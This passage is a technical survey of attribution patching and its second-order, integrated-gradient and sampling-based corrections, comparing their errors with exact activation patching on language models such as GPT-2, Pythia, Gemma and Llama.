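L₃ must now bound changes in the Hessian from every intermediate point, as well as from the start. In the example, two steps give 0.145 from −2 to −1 and 0.242 from −1 to 0, a total of 0.387. The error is 0.006, about half the one-step error. Four steps reduce it to 0.0025 and eight to 0.0007, so the improvement from each doubling approaches the factor of four only gradually.

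### When the correction overshoots

Patching a from −3 to 3 changes the output by 0.905. The slope at −3 is only 0.045, so attribution patching predicts a change of 0.271. Adding the second-order term of 0.736 raises the estimate to 1.007. Since the output starts at 0.047, the corrected prediction is 1.054, which is above the logistic function's upper limit of 1. The error arises because the correction is based on the curve's upward bend at −3 and extends that bend over all six units, although the curve starts to level off at 0.

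Using two steps gives a worse estimate of 1.070. The step from −3 to 0 gives 0.320 instead of the true 0.453. The step from 0 to 3 starts at the steepest point of the curve, where the slope is 0.25 and the second derivative is zero. The method therefore does not account for the curve flattening after 0, and it predicts a rise of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, although the true rise is again 0.453. The second error is more than twice as large as the first and has the opposite sign.

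The 1/K² formula is an upper bound on the error, so it allows this result. The estimate settles with more steps, reaching 0.925 with five and 0.910 with ten. The reliability score for this patch is 2.7, so a researcher would at least have had a warning. Something similar happens in Pythia-410M, a real model. On the task about who gave the bag to whom, a single correction more than doubled the error of attribution patching, while five steps brought it below the uncorrected level.

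### Averaging gradients along the path

There is an older way to deal with a changing slope, which uses no second derivatives. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to explain a network's prediction by its inputs. Applied to a patch, the method replaces the gradient at the start with the average gradient along the path:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

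This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, so it is exact. It also holds for functions with kinks if they are continuous and have a slope almost everywhere. To illustrate the problem it solves, Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a gradient method attributes none of the rise to x. The average slope from 0 to 2 is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1.

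A computer can only average finitely many gradients, and the error depends on where along the path it takes them. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes dividing the path into T equal pieces and taking the gradient in the middle of each piece instead of at its end. The error then falls as 1/T² instead of 1/T, with the same number of gradients. For the patch from −2 to 0, two gradients taken at the ends of the pieces give 0.447, and two taken in the middle give 0.384.

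| Method | Backward passes | From −2 to 0 | From −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change | none | 0.381 | 0.905 |
| First-order estimate | 1 | 0.210 | 0.271 |
| Second-order, one step | 2 | 0.370 | 1.007 |
| Second-order, two steps | 4 | 0.387 | 1.070 |
| Second-order, five steps | 10 | 0.382 | 0.925 |
| Two midpoint gradients | 2 | 0.384 | 0.895 |
| Four midpoint gradients | 4 | 0.382 | 0.912 |

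The advantage of the midpoints extends beyond the logistic function. For any sufficiently smooth output and short enough steps, the error is about (f″(0) − f″(1))/6K² for the multi-step correction and (f″(0) − f″(1))/24T² for the midpoint average. With the same number of steps, the midpoint average has a quarter of the error and needs half as many backward passes. However, Zhang and Wang found that with equal compute the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the multi-step correction did better on the other two. The points at which they computed the gradients may explain part of this.

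For a single component, though, ten-point integrated gradients use ten forward and backward passes to approximate a number that one forward pass with the patch in place would give exactly. Zhang and Wang estimate that the method would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and call it infeasible. Exact patching of the same heads would take a tenth of the forward passes and no backward passes.

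Integrated gradients take less computation when all components share one path. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a version that blends the two inputs in varying proportions and collects the gradients for every connection in the network at once. One motive was that attribution patching fails completely when M measures how far the patched model's predictions diverge from the original ones. Before the patch, M is zero and cannot go lower, so its gradient and every first-order estimate are also zero, while the gradients at the blended inputs are not. Because all components change together along a shared path, the scores include their interactions and no longer estimate the effect of patching one component alone.

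A shared straight path can still cross long flat stretches. These don't distort the exact integral, because the output doesn't change there, but an estimate from a few points may sample only flat stretches and miss the steep part. *EAP-GP* (2025) therefore proposes a path that bends to avoid flat regions, using a step of gradient descent to choose each next point.

### Screening, flagging and fixing

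Zhang and Wang combine their tools in a procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix. It estimates the effects of all components by attribution patching, computes their reliability scores, and adds the second-order term only where the score exceeds a threshold. They recommend a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3, and count an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable. They prove that the error in the summed effects of separate patches is at most the threshold times the sum of the absolute values of the uncorrected estimates, plus the bounds on all the remainders. If that sum is 10 and the threshold is 0.1, leaving those estimates uncorrected adds at most 1 to the error.

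The numerator of the reliability score is the correction, so withholding the correction after computing the score saves no compute. Flagging components makes sense if they then receive a treatment that takes more compute, such as several steps or an exact patch.

The exact patch is usually the better choice. It takes one forward run, whereas a Hessian-vector product takes a forward run and two backward passes, and each backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward runs by Nanda's estimate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed both on Qwen3-8B in a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. One product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, the four-step correction of 256 neurons in a layer took about 132 seconds, while patching all 14,336 neurons of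 the layer exactly took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task.

Zhang and Wang describe a way to make second-order estimates for every component from a single product, which takes much less compute than a separate product for each. They patch all components together, compute Hδ once and read off each component's share. But this share also contains cross terms with all the other components. In the earlier example of M = x × y, raising only one number from 0 has no effect, yet the joint product assigns each number a correction of ½. Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy from numerical analysis, which randomly flips the sign of each component's change and averages over several products, so that the cross terms tend to cancel. This may take many products, because across the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the combined cross terms had a median size 77 times that of a head's own term.

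### Kinks, saturation and missing code

A ReLU is an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that a network made of ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, and that methods based on its Hessian find no interactions. The reliability score can be badly misleading for such a network. Suppose the output rises with slope 1 until x = 2 and is flat afterwards. Patching x from 1 to 3 has a true effect of 1, but the first-order estimate is 2. The second derivative at x = 1 is zero, so the score is zero, the best possible value, even though the estimate is twice the true effect.

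A ReLU's curvature is concentrated at its kink. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a generalised Hessian can account for this curvature under an integral, though not at a single point. The usual remedy is to smooth the kink. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in a trained network with the SoftPlus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows.

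Choosing how much to smooth is difficult. The first section described an output that stays flat until x = 2, for which both estimates miss a true effect of 1. After smoothing with β = 1, the second-order estimate is 0.93, but with β = 10, which follows the original curve much more closely, it is only 0.001. *SmoothHess* (2023) blurs the whole network's output with a bell curve instead of changing the activation functions, and estimates the Hessian of the blurred function from ordinary gradients alone. The image-classifier method in *H-Sets* (2026) still needs a smooth substitute for the ReLU, and uses one that gave less noisy explanations than SoftPlus.

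Most current language models use smooth activation functions such as GeLU and SiLU, for which the Taylor formula is valid. Patching the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, can reintroduce kinks because these networks often contain ReLUs. The second-order estimate can also miss a smooth bend, just as it can miss a kink, when the bend is far from the original activation. For example, if a patch changes the input of a GeLU neuron from −4 to 4, the neuron's output rises by 4, but the second-order estimate of the change is −0.06.

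A saturated softmax causes the same problem inside attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is higher by 8. The first token receives 99.97% of the attention, and the slope of the softmax is close to zero. A patch that swaps the two scores changes the first token's attention by −0.999. The first-order estimate of this change is −0.005, and the second-order estimate is −0.048. The reliability score is about 8, so this failure is easy to detect, but the corrected estimate is only about a twentieth of the actual change.

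The last obstacle is software. Most models now run on FlashAttention, a fast implementation that processes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights between tokens. It has code for the first backward pass but not for differentiating that pass, which Hessian-vector products require. In a PyTorch forum thread titled *RuntimeError*, a user trying to compute these products for a GPT model got an error for this reason, and another user solved the problem by switching to plain attention code. Zhang and colleagues also used plain attention code to compute their derivatives.

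Plain code for computing an attention layer's second derivatives stores tables that grow with the square of the prompt's length. In *FlashBoB*, Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) found that this code ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens for a single layer on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Their replacement computes the exact second derivatives block by block and handled 262,144 tokens on the same hardware.

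## Attribution patching measured against exact patching

Taylor's theorem gives the form of attribution patching's error, but the size of the error depends on how sharply the network's output curves along a particular patch. To measure it, researchers have to run the exact patches and compare the results. These comparisons support using attribution patching to rank small components such as attention heads. Its estimates of the size of the most important effects are much less reliable, and second-order corrections improve them greatly on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

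### Early tests and AtP*

In his first write-up, Nanda suggested that the normalisation step, which divides an activation by its length, is one reason attribution patching does worse on the whole residual stream than on single heads. Replacing the activation (1, 0) with (0, 1) leaves the length at 1. But the length initially decreases along the straight line between the two points, so an estimate from the starting slope gives a final length of 0. Nanda recommended treating the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient.

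In 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* used attribution patching to find circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. The method was better at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand than a slower method that removes connections one at a time and measures the effect of each removal. This was encouraging, but the hand-made circuits may be missing components too.

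Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used exact patches as the standard instead. They had in mind very large searches, such as one over the 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Their procedure ranks all components by attribution patching and then patches them exactly in that order. Overestimates do little harm because the exact patch exposes them, but a component with a badly underestimated effect may rank too low to ever be tested. The researchers therefore counted how many runs of the network the procedure needed to find the components with the largest true effects.

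Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching needed fewer runs than every alternative they tried in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Most of the alternatives patch many components at once and work out the individual effects from the totals. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. It missed some important components, and Kramár and colleagues identified two main causes.

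One cause of error in attribution patching is attention saturation. In the previous section's example, a patch changed a token's attention by −0.999, but the first-order estimate was −0.005. An attention head computes a query vector at the position it writes to and a key vector at each position it can read from. The softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into attention weights. The remedy is to recompute these weights exactly for every patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which gives −0.999 in the example. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs.

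The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through one later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the linear approximation turns the −9 into −10, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0 and the component disappears from the ranking. The remedy, which Kramár and colleagues call GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, dropping the later layer gives 10 and dropping any other layer gives 0, so the new score is 10/11, or about 0.9. GradDrop needs up to one extra backward pass per layer.

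AtP* is attribution patching with both remedies, recomputing the softmax and GradDrop. On a prompt about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, recomputing the softmax gave most of the improvement for attention components, while GradDrop improved the estimates for the most badly underestimated neurons. Two of the three neurons that Kramár and colleagues highlight had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with opposing paths nearly cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect paths cannot explain its underestimate. Cancellation also depends on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend using only the softmax remedy for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

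AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues patched random subsets of the low-ranked ones together and computed an upper bound on the largest effect AtP* could have missed. All of these tests concern the order of the components, and they did not examine how close the estimated effects were to the true ones.

### Errors on fourteen combinations of model and task

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching in June 2026, using three tasks and six models from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. The name task is about who gave something to whom. In the year task, the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" and should favour years after 42. In the factual task, the model predicts the next token of a factual statement. The second prompt had the names swapped in the name task and a random token at one position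 in the other two. The output M was the log-probability of the correct next token.

Their main measure, the top-five error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects over all heads. If the true effects run from −0.2 to 0.8 and the estimates for the top five heads are off by 0.1 on average, the top-five error is 10%. The table gives this error in percent, and each row uses 35 to 280 prompts. The corrections are the second-order ones derived in the previous section. The last column is for integrated gradients with ten points, computed separately for each head.

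| Task and model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Years, GPT-2 | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
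| Years, Pythia-410M | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
| Years, Gemma-2-2B | 7.41 | 0.62 | not run | not run |
| Years, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | not run |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |

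On the name task, the correction works well in four of the five models. Five steps reduce the error from 18.07% to 2.97% in GPT-2 and from 19.78% to 3.54% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The exception is Pythia-410M, where a single correction overshoots and raises the error from 22.34% to 47.48%. Adding a third-order term to the single correction also fails badly. Three steps help a good deal and five bring the error down to 18.03%, but it stops falling after about ten. Zhang and Wang describe this as the predicted 1/K² trend, but an error that followed that trend would keep falling towards zero, whereas this one levels off not far below attribution patching's 22.34%.

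The largest improvement in the table, from 7.41% to 0.62%, is on the year task in Gemma-2-2B, but it is hard to interpret. According to a note to the table, entries are missing from that row because the task needs two-digit numbers that are single tokens, and Gemma splits them. It isn't clear why attribution patching and the single correction could still run on the task. In GPT-2, the five-step correction beat integrated gradients by almost ten percentage points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the errors must vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

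Zhang and Wang write that one correction reduces the top-five error for attention heads by 72% to 90%. Those percentages match the medians they report separately for all heads. On the factual task, one correction reduces the top-five error by only 4% to 17%.

### Small components and large ones

The medians over all components confirm Nanda's early impression. Attribution patching had a median relative error of 4% to 7% for attention heads, but 42% for the whole residual stream in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia-410M. One correction reduced the residual-stream errors to about 14%. Zhang and Wang also patched about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features at each of two layers of GPT-2. There, the estimated effects correlated almost perfectly with the true effects (at least 0.9996). The correction removed over 80% of the small remaining error, but few researchers would need it.

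Attribution patching ranks heads fairly well even when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. Zhang and Wang averaged each head's scores over the prompts and compared the resulting order with the true one. Their rank correlations imply that attribution patching put about 86% of the pairs of heads in the right order on the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, and about 68% on the name task in Pythia-410M. One correction changed these shares by less than a percentage point. Correction matters more near the top of the ranking. On the year task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 70.1% of the true top five heads, while a single correction found 72.5% and five steps found 83.2%.

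Attribution patching greatly underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11). This head detects repeated tokens, which the name task requires because the giver's name occurs twice. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who tested only the top 20 would have missed it. The second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true value, and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score, which predicts the error as a share of the estimate, was 1.32. That is high enough for a clear warning, but the actual error was 3.4 times the estimate.

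Better scores for individual components don't guarantee a better circuit, because the components of a circuit act together. Zhang and Wang tested this with a public benchmark that measures how well a selected part of the network reproduces the behaviour of the whole. The five-step correction did better than both attribution patching and shared-path integrated gradients on both measures in five of six settings. In the sixth, the name task in Gemma-2-2B, shared-path integrated gradients did clearly better on one measure. This may be because it includes interactions between components, which patching each component separately leaves out.

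### How well curvature predicts the errors

Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the output with the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger in three model families, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. They take this as evidence that errors come mainly from the later layers.

The ratio is less informative than it looks because the two curvatures have different units, one describing the output and the other the neuron. Expressing the log-probability in bits instead of natural units would raise every ratio by 44% without changing anything in the network. The low correlation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a common scale. It shows that a neuron's curvature alone cannot predict the error. But like the local correction in the previous section, the comparison leaves out the slope of the later layers,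 and including it might have improved the prediction.

The reliability score does use the network-wide curvature. Zhang and Wang tested whether it could identify bad estimates, those with errors above 50%, among 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M. The AUROC was 0.70, meaning that a random bad estimate had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a random good one (guessing would give 50%). With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the bad estimates, and 36% of the estimates it flagged were bad. In a sample of 1,000 estimates, it would flag 400, of which 144 would be bad, and miss another 18 bad ones. The score is imprecise but usable if a researcher can check 40% of the components exactly.

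The AUROC was much higher when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches, or the quarter with the smallest true effects, exceeding 0.97 in every group and model they examined. This is probably because relative errors are erratic when the effect is close to zero, and a researcher looking for important components can ignore these cases. In another analysis of the same model, however, the threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components instead of 40%, and correcting those reduced the median error by just 10%. Zhang and Wang don't reconcile the two figures, so anyone who uses the score should choose a threshold on their own model, using some exact patches for comparison.

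### The unexplained errors on factual recall

The results are weakest on the factual task, where the top-five errors are still very large after five steps of correction, between 32% and 64%. For comparison, if the five largest effects were 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and the smallest effect of any head were 0, a method that estimated zero for every head would have a top-five error of 66%.

Integrated gradients has almost the same error on factual recall as second-order methods. In Gemma-2-2B, its error is 40.57%. Yet with enough points it must converge to the exact effect, and Zhang and Wang treat it as the upper limit on accuracy. The error of second-order methods therefore doesn't by itself show that factual recall is too nonlinear for them.

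Integrated gradients with ten points and the five-step correction seem to have converged to the same values, which differ from those given by exact patching. The two methods use different information at different points of the path, so they should often disagree if ten points are too few. But they agree to within about 0.1 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and to within 0.5 in Pythia-410M. Using more points also didn't reduce the error of integrated gradients on the name task in Pythia-410M, which was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35.

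The appendices offer several clues about what goes wrong but don't explain it. In the general tests, which also used factual prompts, one correction reduced the median error over all heads from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. When Zhang and Wang replaced the random token with activations from another prompt, or set activations to zero, the median error for Gemma-2-2B on the factual task also fell by about 79%. With meaningful changes, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the average error over all heads fell by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. The correction therefore works for typical heads on factual prompts. The problem is mainly with the heads that have the largest measured effects, or with how the top-five error handles them.

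Rounding is one possible explanation for the disagreement between the estimates and the exact patches. Zhang and Wang kept gradients in 32-bit precision and used mixed precision elsewhere. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so small differences between large logits can disappear or double. If the exact patches ran at this precision, rounding errors could put heads in the top five, and even an accurate estimate of their true effect would not match the measured one. But Zhang and Wang don't say whether the exact patches ran at this precision, and the low median errors are evidence against this explanation unless they came from separate runs. A difference between the two calculations would also produce the disagreement, for example if they held different activations fixed during a patch.

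A follow-up by the same two researchers and Minxing Zheng makes a general failure on factual recall less plausible. Zhang and colleagues patched MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, and the total error of plain attribution patching on factual completion was only 1.8% of the total effect. Neurons have smaller effects than heads, so this figure isn't comparable with the 61% in the table. But integrated gradients gave the same errors to three decimal places with four points as with eight, as a converged method should.

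The cause remains unknown. One could test this directly by patching one of the top five heads on one factual prompt, with everything in 32-bit precision, and increasing the number of points until integrated gradients either matches the exact patch or converges to a different value. If it converges to a different value, one of the two calculations contains a mistake. Until somebody does this, the factual rows are weak evidence about how nonlinear factual recall is. The year-task results in GPT-2 also call for some caution, since integrated gradients has an error of 33% there. The name-task results are more trustworthy because both methods come close to the exact patches, except in Pythia-410M.

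### Measuring a few components and correcting the rest

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a follow-up, Guided-AP, that uses no second derivatives. It patches a few components exactly, measures how far off attribution patching was for them, and uses those errors to adjust the estimates for the other components.

On a single prompt, the method makes 256 exact patches among the neurons of a layer. It ranks the neurons by their estimated effects, divides the ranking into eight equal groups and patches eight neurons from each. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimated effects. The method then takes the median error (true effect minus estimate) of the 64 neurons sampled from the groups and adds it to the estimate of every unpatched neuron. The median is a good choice because a few neurons have enormous errors, which would distort an average.

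The obvious alternative is to use the same time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates exactly and leave the other estimates unchanged. Compared with this, Guided-AP reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on the name task, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. Guided-AP needs a representative sample. Taking the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings and almost doubled it on Gemma's name task.

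The second-order methods perform poorly in this comparison. These results are for the name task in Gemma-2-9B, with error given as a share of the total true effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One second-order correction, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
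| Integrated gradients, eight points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

AtP* made little difference on this task, although Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single prompts. Adding AtP* to exact patching of the largest estimates reduced the error only from 1.292% to 1.286%.

Guided-AP reduces errors that are already small. On the agreement task, exact patches of only 32 neurons brought the error down to 1% in a third of the time that Guided-AP needed. On the name task, reaching 1% with exact patches alone took 2,416 patches and almost eight times as long as Guided-AP.

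It is also unclear why thousands of neurons should share an error, though rounding may be part of the cause here too. Every measured effect is a patched output minus the same unpatched output, so a rounding error in the unpatched output shifts all the measured effects equally, and single neurons have effects small enough for that shift to matter. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the final step of the reference values in 64-bit precision but left the estimates unchanged, the gain on Gemma's name task fell from 17% to 10%. It returned to 16% when they also recalculated the measurements from which the method learns. They didn't run the whole model in 64-bit precision, which would test the idea properly. If rounding does explain much of the shared error, the method is partly correcting for rounding errors in the measurements instead of errors in the linear approximation.

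Errors can also persist across prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches of attention heads on 50 factual prompts and computed the average error for each measured head. They then added these averages to the mean estimates for 100 new prompts, without any further patches. The error of the mean effects fell by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although the 1,600 patches covered less than a fifth of the heads. This correction doesn't require an explanation of why attribution patching is wrong about a head, only that the error tends to be similar across prompts, which makes the method attractive for factual recall in particular.

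On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same procedure increased the error by 52%, probably because the researchers measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimated effect was large. A head's error on those prompts may differ from its usual error, and a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Choosing prompts at random would avoid this bias but would use more patches on unimportant heads. Where the correction helped, it was worth the preparation time only for analyses of more than about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For smaller analyses, exact patches of the largest estimates were better.

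### GIM and RelP have different aims

The methods GIM and RelP also change how the gradient flows backwards through the network. Whether they are improvements depends on what the researcher wants to know.

GIM, by Edin and colleagues, deals with compensation inside attention. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when a patch lowers a head's attention to one token, its attention to the others rises. If two tokens carry the same information, blocking one changes the output very little, because the head still gets the information from the other. An exact patch of one token therefore has an effect near zero, and so does an accurate estimate of that patch. Yet the information matters, and blocking both tokens would remove it. GIM removes the part of the softmax gradient that represents this compensation, so that both tokens receive credit.

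As expected, GIM does poorly when judged against exact patches of single components. In Zhang and Wang's main comparison, its top-five error was higher than that of plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations. On GPT-2's name task, its error was 54.71%, three times that of attribution patching. On the factual task in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM found 24% of the true top five heads, while attribution patching found 46%. These results show that GIM is a poor substitute for an exact patch of one head, but they don't show that it fails at what it is designed to do, which is to find components whose importance is hidden by compensation.

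The evidence is mixed even when methods are measured against exact patching. A smaller comparison on Pythia-410M covered heads in general instead of the top five. GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, while AtP* reached 2.9% and one second-order correction reached 1.0%. AtP* was at a disadvantage because its softmax correction applies to queries and keys, whereas Zhang and Wang patched the heads' outputs. They also list AtP* as using the same amount of compute as attribution patching, although its GradDrop step needs an extra backward pass for each layer.

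RelP, or relevance patching, by Jafari and colleagues, replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from relevance propagation, a family of rules for dividing an output among the components that contributed to it. It is meant to find faithful circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce the behaviour when run without the rest. Zhang and Wang left it out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail, so they did not measure how closely it matches exact patching. A researcher who wants the effect of one particular patch should check the estimate by running that patch exactly. Running the circuit by itself is a more relevant test for choosing a whole circuit, and a method that estimates single patches less accurately could still do better on that test.

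## Experiments on interactions between features

Exact patching and its approximations mostly measure one component at a time. Researchers change many at once when they assemble a circuit or steer with several features, and the separate effects may not add up to the joint effect, even when each is measured exactly. How well they add up seems to depend heavily on the kind of change. The separate effects predicted the joint effects very well in experiments that removed features from one late layer, but poorly in an experiment that added steering vectors at many layers.

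### What single patches cannot show

In the earlier example of M = x × y with both numbers at 0, a search that patches one component at a time discards both x and y, because M changes only when both are patched together.

The Hessian of M has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The zeros on the diagonal mean that the slope for x doesn't change as x moves, and likewise for y. Second-order corrections of single patches use only the diagonal, so they are zero as well. The off-diagonal entries mean that each unit of y raises the slope for x by 1, and the reverse. If a joint patch changes components i and j by δᵢ and δⱼ, then

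interaction ≈ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ is the block of the Hessian that links the two components. The exact interaction needs four outputs:

interaction = M(both) − M(i only) − M(j only) + M(neither)

In the example, both formulas give 1.

Measuring every interaction is difficult because n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. GPT-2's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features has 134 million pairs. Zhang and Wang leave the cross terms out of their correction and estimate that measuring them would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. This estimate looks too high for components in the same layer, because one product gives a component's interactions with all the others. For example, if M = xy + 3xz, multiplying the Hessian by a unit change in x gives (0, 1, 3), which contains the interactions of x with both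 y and z. The local estimates therefore need only one product per component, although the number of results still grows with n². Exact measurements need a separate run for every pair.

### Integrated Hessians

Integrated gradients divides a change in the output among features by averaging the gradient along a path. Each feature's share is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients a second time, to the share. For two different features, the result is

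Γᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ Hᵢⱼ(a + αβδ) dα dβ

This is a weighted average of the off-diagonal Hessian entry along the path from a to a + δ. A similar formula with an extra first-order term gives each feature a main effect Γᵢᵢ. These values add up to the exact change in the output.

Integrating along a path can reveal an interaction even when the output is flat at both ends of the path. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on exclusive-or, where the output is high if exactly one of two features is on. Its output was flat around all four possible inputs, so the Hessian at each was zero. Integrated gradients gave the same attributions when both features were on as when both were off. Integrated Hessians distinguished the two cases by finding a negative interaction when both were on.

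The division of credit can be misleading, however. For M = x × y and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ for x with y and Γ for y with x are ¼ each. The other half of the change goes to the main effects of x and y, although neither changes M alone. Zhang and Wang point out that the method gives the Hessian term a weight of ¼, when Taylor's formula requires ½. They used the method to correct single patches, which isn't its purpose. Its errors were 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points higher than those of their five-step correction.

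Janizek and colleagues compared Integrated Hessians with four other methods on simulated data with ten features and 20 interacting pairs. They removed the interactions in the order each method ranked them, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error rose. Integrated Hessians found the important interactions after fewer removals than every other method except a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, a measure from game theory. They estimated that computing the sampled index would take 1,000 hours on a task with 500 features.

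They also applied the method to DistilBERT, a small language model that they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network classified the sentence as negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". In DistilBERT, several negative adjectives about the same film interacted positively with each other, because one is enough to make a review negative and each further one adds less.

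Explanations based on feature interactions are hard to check, because a plausible interaction may not be one the model uses. The best evidence comes from a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. Integrated Hessians found a negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, and external data confirmed that this interaction exists.

### HETA scores tokens, not pairs

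Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use the Hessian to estimate how much each token of a prompt contributes to the next word. Their score for token i is

score(i) = flow(i) × (½ × curvature(i) + ½ × loss(i))

The flow is the token's share of the attention paths that lead to the predicted word. The curvature is the size of the second derivatives of that word's log-probability, estimated with Hessian-vector products in random directions. The loss is how much masking the token changes the model's predicted probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

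Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models, from Qwen2.5 3B to Llama-3.1 70B. In one test, they perturbed the prompt according to each method's scores and measured how much the output changed. On texts in which distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA scored 10.3 in GPT-J, and the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. Another test used 2,000 paragraphs that join an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. HETA scored 4.80 in GPT-J, and the next best method scored 3.60. This measure is defined as the share of the total score on the relevant tokens minus the share on the story, which cannot exceed 1, so the scale of these two numbers is unclear.

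The Hessian accounts for only part of the method's performance. On the perturbation test in GPT-J, averaged over the datasets, the full method scored 9.78, the Hessian alone 2.89 and the flow alone 3.12. When Pramanik and colleagues replaced the second derivatives with squared gradients, the time for 1,000 examples fell from 455 to 240 seconds, but the F1 score for agreement with the annotated evidence also fell, from 0.89 to 0.81.

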